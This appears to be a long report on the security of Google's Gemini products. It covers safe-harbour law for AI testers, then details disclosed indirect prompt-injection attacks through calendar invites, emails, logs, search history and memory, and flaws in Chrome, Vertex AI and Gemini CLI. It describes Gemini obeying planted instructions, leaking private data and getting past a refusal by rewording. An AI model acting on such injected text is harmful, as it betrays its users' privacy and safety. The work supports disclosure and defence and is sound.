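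A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing within its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI and 18 percent of the others. Since 48 of the 168 policies mention AI, about 54 policies have the clause, which is a fifth of the 264 vendors. Companies that write fuller policies tend to both mention AI and protect researchers, so the first probably doesn't cause the second. Piao and colleagues also classified passages partly by their headings, so they may have missed some promises under other headings.

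A tester's legal protection depends on how each company words its policy. OpenAI authorises testing that complies with its policy, and extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though it does not reward the results. A person testing jailbreaks on ChatGPT therefore has a written promise to rely on. Anthropic promises not to pursue anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it decides what counts as good faith. It excludes adversarial testing of its models from its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* but invites reports of jailbreaks by email, so it is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks a model uninvited has the same protection. Anyone planning more than a few attempts would be wise to apply to Anthropic's model safety programme or ask the company first.

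Anthropic also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws. This is a little circular, since testers want a safe harbour in case a test breaks the law. The company's permission helps under the CFAA, where liability depends on whether access was authorised, but it can't waive other companies' rights or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google said in 2024 that the exception allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through a product's feedback buttons, though it prefers to receive detailed reports through its bug-hunting site. The exception should help researchers whose tests produce content that the policy normally forbids. But it is narrower than a promise not to sue, and it doesn't permit them to access another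 person's account.

### Good faith under US law

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the statute. A later administration could withdraw the policy, and a company can still sue.

IBM's safe harbour (2025) defines good-faith security research in words that closely follow the Department's. The tester must access the computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that class of product, or its users, safer. HackerOne adds that research for extortion is never in good faith, and advises people to ask the company about borderline conduct before attempting it.

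The definition fits someone who shows that a malicious email can make Gemini leak a stranger's files. It is a poorer fit for someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients, because there may be no security flaw. Jailbreaks fall between these cases. Security research has voluntary safe harbours, established disclosure customs and the support of the Department's policy, but research on AI safety and trustworthiness lacks comparable protection, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

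Copyright law has the same gap. The US Copyright Office considered but did not grant an exemption from section 1201 for AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still calls the outcome a partial win for people who test AI models, because the remaining risk concerns only some techniques. The Center thinks that breaking encryption for AI research with no security purpose probably remains unlawful. Typing an unusual prompt into a chatbot doesn't break encryption, so most testers of assistants have more reason to think about the CFAA and their accounts.

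### The campaign for an AI safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, which asked AI companies to give good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, meaning a promise not to suspend their accounts for their tests. The second promise matters because a company can quickly end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

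According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the paper it is based on assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. An open letter accompanying the paper attracted more than 350 signatories. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

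Account protection is the harder promise for a company to make, because its monitoring staff see a person repeatedly asking for forbidden information, and a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Vetting researchers in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their biological bounties, solves much of this problem but lets the company choose who examines its product. Researchers with awkward questions or no institution behind them may not be accepted.

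Some companies have since adopted or offered clearer terms. IBM published its safe harbour in February 2025. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of terms that a company can use to authorise and protect testing of its AI systems. Unlike the usual security clause, it also covers AI safety and unintended model behaviour. Adoption is voluntary, even for programmes on HackerOne, so a tester should check whether the vendor has adopted it.

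No safe harbour covers everything a model might produce. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many places whatever the person's purpose, so a researcher must not try to generate it as evidence that a filter fails. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found only one that gave guidance on handling this material. The AI developers' own channels in the survey, including Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, gave none.

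### Testing without harming anyone

OpenAI and Anthropic set very similar rules for safe testing, and following them is the best evidence of good faith if anyone later questions a test. Suppose a tester suspects that an email can make an assistant leak a private document. The tester creates two accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim, and fills the victim's account with invented documents. One document contains a random phrase that appears nowhere else. The tester then sends the email from the attacker's account to the victim's and asks the assistant about the day's messages.

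If the phrase reaches a server that the tester controls, the test has succeeded, and the tester does not need to try the same email on a colleague to confirm the result. Anthropic forbids any attack that compromises an account other than the tester's own, and OpenAI requires testers to get its authorisation before they interact with such an account. Both rules apply even if the stolen file would be trivial.

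Anthropic asks testers to register with an address issued by HackerOne and to add their HackerOne name to the header of each request. This helps its staff tell a test from a real attack.

Instructions planted for a test on a public web page or in a shared calendar may reach a stranger's assistant by accident, so the tester should put them where only the test accounts will look and remove them afterwards. Connected software needs similar care because it often belongs to another company. OpenAI requires anyone testing connections through the Model Context Protocol to follow the third party's terms, and OpenAI's permission does not authorise an attack on the third party's server.

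Anthropic tells testers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. Once the random phrase has arrived, reading the rest of the victim account adds no proof, and using the access to explore the vendor's internal systems could break the rules even if the original finding was valid. A harmless change, such as adding a calendar entry called "test" to the tester's own second account, is also enough to prove a rogue action.

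Testers have to judge how many times to repeat a test. A vendor that asks for a 50 percent success rate expects several attempts, but Anthropic prohibits tools that generate substantial traffic, and both companies forbid disrupting their services. A few dozen runs spaced out over time will usually give a usable estimate of the success rate without resembling an attack on the service.

Sometimes a test exposes another person's data despite these precautions. OpenAI tells testers to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data, which would include screenshots and log files. Anthropic also forbids keeping the data and wants the report to mention that the tester accessed it. The tester can describe the kind of information that appeared without reproducing it. At both companies, testers lose the protection if they ask for money before handing over the details or threaten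 to publish them.

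## Indirect prompt injection: attacks through text that Gemini reads

The bake-sale email that asked for a haiku was harmless because its writer didn't want Gemini to fetch or change anything. Stealing a stranger's private documents takes more steps, so a researcher looking for this kind of flaw asks four questions. Where can an outsider place text? When does Gemini read it? Which tool calls can Gemini then make? How can data leave the account, or an action take effect?

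### The four links

The answers form a chain, with links that can be called placement, reading, tool call and outlet.

Placing text where Gemini will read it is usually easy. Anyone who knows a Gmail address can send a message to it, and many calendars show an invitation before the owner has accepted it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explain in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Gemini, that Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone, from known senders only, or only once the user has responded by email. They expect most people to keep the default. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some people from choosing it.

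Text in a mailbox or calendar can't affect the model until the surrounding software retrieves it and adds it to the context, normally because the owner has asked for something. The attacker has to guess what the owner will ask, and a question about the week's appointments is a safe guess.

Even a model that follows the attacker's instructions completely can do only what its tools allow. Those tools depend on the product and the device. For example, Gemini may have more tools on an Android phone than on the web.

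To steal data, an attacker has to get it sent somewhere they can read it, such as a web server's log or a calendar entry that other people can see. For a rogue action, the tool call has to reach something that can carry it out, such as the motor that opens a window. An attack can also work without a harmful tool call if the victim reads a false answer and acts on it.

An attack needs every step to work, so it can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Suppose an email instructs Gemini to forward a private thread to a stranger. If the mail system discards the email, or the software ignores unknown senders when it gathers material for an answer, Gemini never reads it. If the software asks the user before sending anything, the user can refuse. And if Gemini can send mail only within the company, the stranger receives nothing.

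A link is hard to break completely because each one has many alternatives. Google may block one outlet and leave a dozen open, and the attacker needs only one. If a filter stops nine in ten malicious emails, the link is less reliable but not broken, since an attacker who sends 50 versions still gets about five through. Limits on tool calls and outlets have an advantage because ordinary software can enforce them however the attacker words the text, while a filter or a trained model has to judge the wording itself. Google uses both kinds of defence in layers.

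Security staff divide conventional attacks into stages, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies those stages to language models. In one attack from the study by Nassi and colleagues, the poisoned calendar event gives the attacker initial access. Persuading the model that its job is to open links counts as privilege escalation, and spying on the victim by video is the objective. The stages make it easier to compare prompt injections with other malware, but the four links are more useful to a tester because each one identifies something Google could change.

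### Miggo's calendar invitation

In January 2026, Miggo Security, an application security company, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker read someone's private meetings. Google confirmed the finding and has since mitigated the flaw, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), which quotes Miggo's report at length.

The attacker put the instructions in the description of a calendar event and invited the victim to it. The instructions were in ordinary language and looked like something a user might reasonably ask for, so a filter that searched for computer code or suspicious strings would have found nothing.

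The text had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer, Gemini loaded the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of the relevant events, including the attacker's event. This put the attacker's instructions in the same context as the victim's question.

Following those instructions, Gemini summarised all the victim's meetings on a chosen day and created a new event. Both steps are normal for a calendar assistant. Gemini had the victim's permission to see the meetings, and the feature is designed partly to create events.

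Gemini wrote the summary into the new event's description. In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could read the summary there. The victim saw only a reply that the time slot was free.

Google could have stopped this attack at any of the four steps, although most of the remedies have drawbacks. Hiding invitations from unknown senders would block strangers, but it would also hide some real meetings and wouldn't stop a colleague. Gemini could leave out event descriptions when a user asks only about free time, but people also ask what a meeting is about. Requiring confirmation before Gemini creates an event would alert the victim, but only if they read the request. Making these events private by default would be the least disruptive, since few people need colleagues to see what an assistant has just written.

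The step that let the data out also depended most on the victim's settings. If the attacker couldn't have seen the calendar, the summary would have stayed with its owner as a puzzling extra entry.

Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, argues that conventional security tools look for dangerous patterns in an input, but a request to summarise Tuesday's meetings in a new calendar entry is dangerous only if an outsider wrote it. Eliyahu therefore wants defences that track where text came from and treat the model as a program whose privileges must be controlled.

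### How private data gets out

The calendar entry was an unusual outlet for data. The classic one dates from 2023, when Google had just given Bard, since renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Singh, writing for HackerOne, reports that Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, worked on the flaw with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison called it the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard involving the new access.

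Bard could format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that can include an image by giving its web address. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack that used this to leak private text from a conversation. The attacker shared a Google Doc containing instructions for Bard to put earlier text from the conversation into an image's address. When Bard displayed its answer, the victim's browser requested the image without a click from the victim, which sent the text to the attacker's server as part of the address.

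Google already had a defence against this. Bard's web page allowed browsers to load images only from Google's own addresses, so a request to an unknown server would have failed. But Google also runs Apps Script, a service that lets anyone host a small program at a Google address for free. The researchers used it to collect the data, and the rule didn't block the requests because they went to a Google address. Google said it had fixed the problem.

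Later, Google also restricted how Gemini displays links. Techzine reports that Google then took no further steps against the underlying prompt injection, because nobody knew of a remaining way to get the data out. This was reasonable as long as nobody knew of one, since the attack needed both the injection and a way to get the data out.

*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes three flaws in Gemini products, all of which Google has since repaired. One, in the tool that fetches web pages for Gemini to summarise, provided another way to get data out. Tenable's researchers had noticed that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and that it redirected links through a Google address. These controls applied only to what appeared in the answer, so the researchers reasoned that a tool that contacts outside servers might avoid them.

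The researchers could make Gemini fetch a page from their server with the user's saved information in the address, which the server then recorded. Nothing suspicious had to appear on the screen. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* adds that location data could be sent out the same way, that the tool did not sufficiently check the destination, and that Gemini did not ask for confirmation.

Gemini had refused the researchers' first, plainly worded attempt. They then used the feature that displays its reasoning to see how it called the browsing tool, and when they wrote their request in the same format, Gemini complied. The refusal had depended on the wording, which is a weak basis for a security control. Google's fix now prevents data from leaving through the browsing tool during an indirect prompt injection, and Tenable confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

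The Bard and Tenable leaks both sent out private data inside a web address, which a browser requested in the Bard leak and Gemini's own tool requested in the Tenable leak. Miggo's attack didn't use a web address. Praetorian, another security company, argues that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a potential outlet for data, according to The Hacker News. If so, Google can't keep up by blocking known outlets one at a time, and each new connected app will add more.

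### Ways in through logs, search history and company files

The other two flaws Tenable found started in places where few users would expect an outsider's text, unlike an email or invitation.

Companies that run software on Google Cloud can ask Gemini Cloud Assist to explain log entries, the records a server keeps of the requests it receives. Each request includes a line that identifies the visitor's software, and the visitor can write anything there. Tenable sent a test service a request with instructions in that line, and the service logged it. When a user later asked Gemini to explain the log entry, Gemini included Tenable's message and a phishing link in its explanation. The user could see the injected text only by expanding the details.

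The attacker needed only a service that accepted requests from the internet, not an account or a password. Someone could have sent the same text to many companies and waited for an administrator to investigate an error. That administrator would have had unusual power over the company's systems and would have been reading advice from a tool the company trusted.

Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link. It also described a more serious attack, in which Gemini would look up the company's cloud resources or misconfigured permissions and put the results into a link. Tenable thought this should work because Gemini had permission to query those resources. Google responded by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries, which both versions of the attack relied on. Outsiders can still write text into the logs, which is necessary for the logs to be useful.

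The flaw in search history affected a version of Gemini that tailors its answers to a user's past Google searches. If the victim visited the attacker's website, a script made the browser submit the attacker's searches to Google, which saved them with the victim's own. When the victim next used the personalised model, Gemini read the attacker's searches as part of the victim's history and followed the instructions in them.

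Long entries and certain characters didn't get through, so the researchers split their instructions across several searches. They also repeated the instructions many times, which made the attack more reliable against victims with a long search history. Gemini then answered with a link that contained the victim's saved information, and clicking the link sent that information to the attacker. Google withdrew the vulnerable model.

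A search history is a particularly good place to hide an injected prompt because it looks like a record of what the user wanted. In this case the user's browser had sent the searches, so a defence that only labelled material as coming from the user or from an outsider would have wrongly attributed them to the user.

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise and named it GeminiJack. An attacker could send or share an item containing hidden instructions and wait for an employee's routine search to retrieve it. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the attack could have led to the theft of emails, calendars and documents. Google has fixed the flaw.

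SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma called GeminiJack an architectural weakness. The label seems fair, since an enterprise search tool is useful because it combines material from many sources, and some of that material comes from outside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that the weakness also affected Vertex AI Search, which other companies use to build their own search tools.

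Noma also described GeminiJack as "zero-click", a term that security companies use loosely. Strictly, a zero-click attack succeeds without the victim doing anything. GeminiJack needed an employee to run a search, and Miggo's attack needed the victim to ask a question, although Eliyahu said it required no direct user interaction. Nassi and colleagues propose "1/2-click", a more accurate term, for attacks that need the victim to do something they already do several times a day. To judge the danger, it helps to know what the victim had to do and how often people do it.

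### Fourteen attacks on Gemini's users

Nassi and colleagues carried out the broadest of these studies, including the best-known demonstration, in which a calendar invitation opened the windows of an apartment. On their website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair explain that they wanted to change the belief, common among security professionals, that attacks on AI were impractical. Many had concluded this because a lot of earlier research had fooled image classifiers with tiny changes to pictures, which often required access to the model's internals, expensive hardware and specialist skills. The three researchers set out to show that someone with a laptop and the victim's email address could attack a product already in use.

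They tested Gemini on the web, the Gemini mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They put instructions in the titles of calendar events and the subject lines of emails, and they also counted the names of shared files as a place where an attacker could put them. They used only their own accounts and homes, and recorded the results on video.

The study describes 14 attack scenarios, 11 of which the researchers demonstrated. They relied on earlier work by Rehberger for another, false information in Gemini's saved memory. They argued from their demonstrations that the remaining two, phishing and a self-spreading worm, were also possible. For instance, a link to a harmless fundraising page could just as well have led to a fake login page.

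Google had built some protection into the assistant's structure. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. The agents keep their contexts separate, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. A poisoned event should therefore have affected only the calendar agent. But the user had asked to hear the event's title, so the calendar agent passed it to the orchestrator, along with the instructions.

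The researchers also delayed the harmful step by planting text that made Gemini wait for the user's next message, often a simple thank-you, so the tool call appeared to follow from something the user had said. Several attacks on Gemini use this delay, which can get around any rule that blocks sensitive tools only while the model is processing outside material.

The study groups the attacks into five classes by how far they reach:

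- Short-term context poisoning affects only the current conversation. Google Assistant read abuse aloud to the user, for example, and Gemini recommended an investment that the attacker had chosen.
- Long-term memory poisoning changes what Gemini stores about the user and so affects later conversations.
- Tool misuse turns an agent's own tools against the user. The calendar agent read the poisoned event and then deleted another one.
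- In automatic agent invocation, one agent reads the text and a different agent does the damage.
- Automatic app invocation goes beyond Gemini and opens other apps on the phone. It works only on Android, where the assistant has permission to launch them.

The smart-home attacks are examples of automatic agent invocation. The user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read out the invitation's poisoned title, and the user thanked it. Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. The devices carried out a valid command from an assistant their owner had authorised, without anyone breaking into them or the home network.

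The researchers made Gemini open other apps. It joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the user. It also opened a web page that started a file download and revealed the phone's approximate location through the phone's internet address. To steal data, the researchers sent two invitations. Instructions in one made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings, and instructions in the other made it open that address. The researchers' server received six meeting titles. In the email version, it received the subject of one message, which proves that the method worked but is much less than a whole mailbox.

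### How serious the attacks are

The researchers rated the attacks by adapting a method that carmakers use for security risks. They scored each attack's impact on the victim's finances, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four scores. They rated likelihood by averaging scores from 0 to 3 for six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. A higher score means an easier attack.

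Nearly all the attacks got the same scores. The attacker needs ordinary equipment (3), some computing skill (2) and the victim's email address (2), can strike at any time (3) after less than a day's work (3), and relies on a common action by the user (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. The last column below gives the researchers' estimate with their recommended defences in place.

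| Attack | Class | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive answers | Short-term context | High | Low |
| Spam | Short-term context | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing (argued) | Short-term context | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation (earlier work) | Long-term memory | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Agent invocation | Critical | Medium |
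| Switching on the boiler | Agent invocation | High | Low |
| Controlling the lights | Agent invocation | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | App invocation | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | App invocation | High | Low |
| Streaming video | App invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | App invocation | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing emails | App invocation | Critical | Medium |
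| Worm (argued) | App invocation | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73 percent of the threats are high to critical, but 10 of the 14 threats they list have those ratings, which is 71 percent. The share is fairly robust. If one factor dropped by a point, the likelihood would fall to "likely" and the critical ratings to "very high", but the same ten attacks would still be rated high or above.

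Some individual ratings are more debatable. Opening the windows is rated critical because of a privacy harm: somebody might photograph the occupant through them. A burglar climbing in is the more obvious danger, but it scores one step lower on the safety scale and would have made the overall risk "very high" instead of critical. The worm is also rated critical, although nobody built it.

More importantly, none of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions. "Very likely" means the attack is easy to attempt. An attack that failed nine times in ten would get the same score as one that always worked, and a video of one success could come from either. The study establishes that the demonstrated attacks were possible in a product people were using, but it provides much less evidence about what share of users an attacker could have harmed.

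The estimate for the risk with defences is more fragile. The recommended defences include keeping agents' contexts apart, asking the user before a tool acts on outside material, and comparing what Gemini would do with and without that material. The researchers assume that an attacker would then need AI expertise (1), a cluster of specialised processors (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). Opportunity (3) and user interaction (2) stay the same:

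(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

The result is just below 1.2, the cutoff for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the six medium risks to high. The researchers also chose the new scores by judgement, without building the defences and attacking them.

Google's response, which the paper prints in full, called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on themselves and filmed them. Google also thanked the researchers and said that their report had led it to speed up work already in progress. Before the researchers published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked.

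Google said in June 2025 that it now broadly required approval for potentially risky operations on Workspace data. But about seven months later, Miggo published an attack in which Gemini wrote details of private meetings into a new event without telling the user. Google may not have classed creating an event as risky, or Miggo may have tested before the protection reached that feature. If the defences were fully in place, an attacker could get past them with one plausible-sounding paragraph, without a cluster of processors or months of preparation.

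### Attacks that persist in memory

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. If the victim deletes the invitation and starts a new chat, the attacker's text is gone. But Gemini can save facts about a user for future conversations, and an attacker who changes those facts affects those conversations too.

Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, showed that a document could change what Gemini remembers. Gemini generally does not use its memory tool while processing untrusted material, but Rehberger got around this by delaying the change until the user had replied. In his demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a document and continued the conversation, and Gemini saved invented personal details. It later repeated a false age as fact. At the time, only paying subscribers had the memory feature.

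Gemini is almost certain to read a saved entry because the software routinely adds stored facts to new conversations, whereas it reads an email only when a question retrieves it. The entry also has no visible connection to the outsider who wrote it. It appears in a list that the user believes contains only their own information, and deleting the original document does not remove it.

The harm depends on what the entry contains. A false age or hobby may distort some answers, but a false allergy or employer could do more damage because the user might not notice why the advice is bad. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a standing instruction to recommend a particular investment, which would work as an advertisement in every later conversation. They also cite Rehberger's research on ChatGPT, in which an attacker could use a poisoned memory to keep sending commands and extract data.

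Google told Rehberger that it considered the likelihood and the impact low. Nassi and colleagues also gave disinformation through memory the lowest rating among their 14 threats. They describe its impact as minor in their text, which would make the risk medium under their method, but as negligible in their table. Neither score accounts for how long an effect lasts, so a false entry that misleads someone for a year counts the same as one that does so for an afternoon. Under Google's current reward table, however, persistence is a reason to pay.

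Saved memory is also valuable to attackers because it gathers personal details in one short list, so anyone who can read it learns a good deal about the user without searching the mailbox. Tenable's attacks on the search history and the browsing tool both targeted saved information.

Users have some protection, because Gemini displays a notice when it saves something, with a link to the list of saved entries, which they can read and delete. But the notice appears after the change, in the middle of a conversation about something else. Rehberger recommends that Gemini get the user's approval before it saves anything, and that it require confirmation for every sensitive tool once a conversation contains untrusted material. The second rule would also cover the delayed attacks on calendars and smart homes, but it would cause many more interruptions for people who use Gemini mainly to deal with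 other people's emails.

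## Software flaws around the model: browser, command line and cloud

The attacks on calendars and memory work because Gemini follows instructions in text it shouldn't obey. Other serious findings come from ordinary programming errors in the software around the model, of kinds that security engineers knew about long before AI assistants existed. These errors do more damage in an assistant because Google has given it access to cameras, files or cloud accounts, and an attacker who takes over the software gets that access too.

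### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Extensions are small programs that people add to a browser, for example to block advertisements. Chrome lets an extension with a fairly basic permission intercept and change the traffic between the browser and a website, which ad blockers need to do. An extension is therefore allowed to alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, but Chrome's security rules forbid it from altering the browser itself.

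Chrome's built-in Gemini panel loads the same web app as a Gemini tab. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could change the app in the panel as well as in the tab. Chrome treated the app like any other website, even though the panel gave it powers that ordinary websites don't have. The flaw, CVE-2026-0628, is rated high severity.

Unit 42's test extension switched on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, read local files and folders, and took screenshots of other tabs. It could also show a phishing page inside the panel, which users have good reason to trust. The victim only had to click the Gemini button.

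The attack requires the victim to have installed a malicious extension, and Unit 42 acknowledges that such attacks often attract little interest for that reason. It counters that attackers have put a growing number of malicious extensions in the web stores, and have bought or hijacked legitimate ones and sent harmful updates to their existing users. Palo Alto Networks benefits from this argument because it sells a browser that it says blocks these attacks. Even so, many users would grant an ad blocker the same permission without much thought. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its account.

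### Predictable storage names in Vertex AI

Google Cloud customers keep files in storage containers called buckets. No two buckets can share a name, even if they belong to different customers. Google's Vertex AI software for Python temporarily stored a customer's files in a bucket whose default name combined the customer's project ID, a fixed phrase and the region. Anyone who knew the project ID could work out the name and create the bucket first.

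*Kicking the Bucket*, by Amiad, describes three cases of bucket squatting in Google's products. In this attack, an outsider creates a storage bucket with the name that the software will later use for a customer's files. The software checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it stored the customer's files in the outsider's bucket without a warning. The developers had evidently assumed that a bucket with the customer's project ID in its name would belong to the customer.

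The Vertex AI flaw, CVE-2026-2473, was in a feature for comparing versions of a model. An attacker who created a bucket with the customer's default name could steal a model or tamper with it. The attacker could also run code on an engineer's computer, because the software saved some files as pickles, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. The attack failed if the customer already had a bucket with the default name.

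Google fixed this in version 1.133.0, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say customers don't need to do anything. This advice is a little puzzling, because Amiad traces the flaw to software that customers install on their own machines, where old copies can remain for years. Unless Google also changed something on its servers, anyone with an older version would still need to update it.

The same error then turned up in the function that uploads models. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026), a researcher at Unit 42, found the same default name and missing ownership check in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, both later than the first repair. An attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace an uploaded model before Vertex AI read it, and Hadad wrote a small program that reacted in about 0.8 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on the servers hosting it and could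 steal the credentials there.

Google completed the second repair in version 1.148.0, which checks who owns the bucket. The Hacker News (2026) found no CVE number for the flaw at the time of its report, so a company that tracks flaws by CVE number could have missed this one.

### Internal files in the code sandbox

Like ChatGPT, Gemini can run Python code in a sandbox. In August 2024, Google invited 16 bug hunters to a live hacking event in Las Vegas, where Roni Carta and Justin Gardner tested a preview of Gemini and won the award for most valuable hacker. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how they hacked Gemini.

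Google offered $100,000 for breaking out of the sandbox, but the two hunters looked at what was inside it instead, as a member of Google's security team had suggested. Users could replace the Python code that Gemini wrote with their own, so the hunters used it to list the sandbox's files and found a 579-megabyte program. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they printed the program on the screen in pieces and reassembled it on their own computer.

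The program contained directories of Google's internal Python source code, which gave the article its title, but Google's security team had approved that code for exposure before the launch. The actual leak was a set of internal definition files in the same program. These files describe how Google's systems structure the data they exchange, including the categories for classifying user data and the formats of internal security credentials. They contained no user data, but they would help an attacker understand Google's systems.

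Google's reviewers had checked the contents of the sandbox, but an automatic build step had added the definition files in case the program needed them. The program didn't, so Google could leave them out without affecting the feature.

### The command-line tool in 2025

Gemini CLI, the agent for programmers' terminals, normally asks before it runs a command on the user's computer. To avoid repeated prompts, a user can put a command on an allowlist for the rest of the session. In June 2025, two days after Google released the tool, the security company Tracebit reported that an attacker could get around this list.

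A single line typed into a terminal can contain several commands. The tool checked only the first one, so if the user had approved a text search, a line that began with a text search and then did something else would run without further approval.

Tracebit combined this error with a prompt injection. It hid instructions inside a long standard software licence in a project's introductory file. An experienced programmer would recognise the licence and stop reading, but Gemini would process all of it. When the user asked about the project, Gemini first requested permission for an ordinary search. It then ran a longer command that also sent Tracebit's server the user's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. Blank space in the command pushed the harmful part out of view.

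Google first rated the report low severity, then raised the rating to nearly the highest about four weeks later. The fixed version shows the full command and asks the user to approve each additional program in it.

Google told Tracebit that its security model for the tool centred on sandboxing and that users without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But the tool ran without a sandbox by default, so most of the protection depended on users changing a setting. Tracebit also tried the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and found neither vulnerable, partly because both analysed commands more carefully. Other people independently found Google's weak check within the first month. That October, a researcher who publishes as xplo1t-sec received a reward for another flaw in how the tool interpreted commands.

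### From a public issue to Google's own code

Programmers also run Gemini CLI automatically on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Google used it there to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post in public. Each new issue started a workflow, an automatic job on a temporary computer, in which Gemini read the issue and chose a label for it. Since nobody was present to approve commands, the workflow used a mode that approves everything. An allowlist was supposed to limit Gemini to a few commands.

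In that mode, the tool ignored the allowlist. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *My Agentic Trust Issues* how a stranger could have used this error to take control of the tool's source code. The stranger would first have put a prompt injection in a public issue, after which Gemini could run any command on the temporary computer. Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, reported the error to Google in April 2026.

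Google's developers had deliberately kept the workflow's token, a temporary password for acting on GitHub, out of Gemini's environment. But an earlier step in the job had saved a copy in a file on the same computer, and Gemini could read that file. The stolen token couldn't change any code, but it could start other workflows, including one with a token that could change code. With that second token, an attacker could have altered Gemini CLI itself and reached everyone who installed the next version.

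On a real Google repository (a project's store of code), Lisichkin's injection made Gemini post an access key and other credentials in a public issue, which Pillar immediately cleared. He demonstrated the full takeover only on copies of the workflows in Pillar's own account, after loosening Gemini's instructions. This is good evidence that the software would have permitted a takeover, but it doesn't show how often Gemini would have followed the injected instructions under Google's original setup.

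At least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow, according to Pillar. Google's published examples followed the same pattern, so outside organisations had copied it too. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories and corrected its examples. From version 0.39.1, the tool applies the allowlist even when it approves commands automatically.

The advisory, listed in the public OSV database as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), also covers a flaw found by Elad Meged of Novee Security. When Gemini CLI ran automatically, it loaded settings from whatever folder it was working in, even if a stranger had submitted the files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that malicious settings could run commands on the host computer before the sandbox started. The attack didn't involve the model, so it needed no prompt injection. The tool now loads such settings only if someone has explicitly marked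 the folder as trusted.

### What recurred

In both 2025 and 2026, the attacker's text was in material that Gemini was supposed to read, Google relied on an allowlist that did not limit what Gemini could run, and the commands Gemini ran could reach credentials. But the 2025 attack needed a user to approve a harmless command and mainly put that user's computer at risk. By 2026, the same tool was running unattended with credentials for Google's own repositories, so a similar mistake threatened everyone who used the tool.

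The allowlist then failed a third time. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a test, weeks after the April repair, in which Gemini ran a program that was not on the list. The workflow's settings still used an old name for the list. The current version of the tool checked only for the new name, so it found no list and allowed every command.

This time the computer held a file that let the workflow log in to Google Cloud. The workflow's cloud account had permission to impersonate any other service account in its project, including one that could edit most of the project's contents. Google told Lisichkin that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues. However, the setup script Google gave customers granted the same permission, so a company that followed the instructions might have exposed something more valuable.

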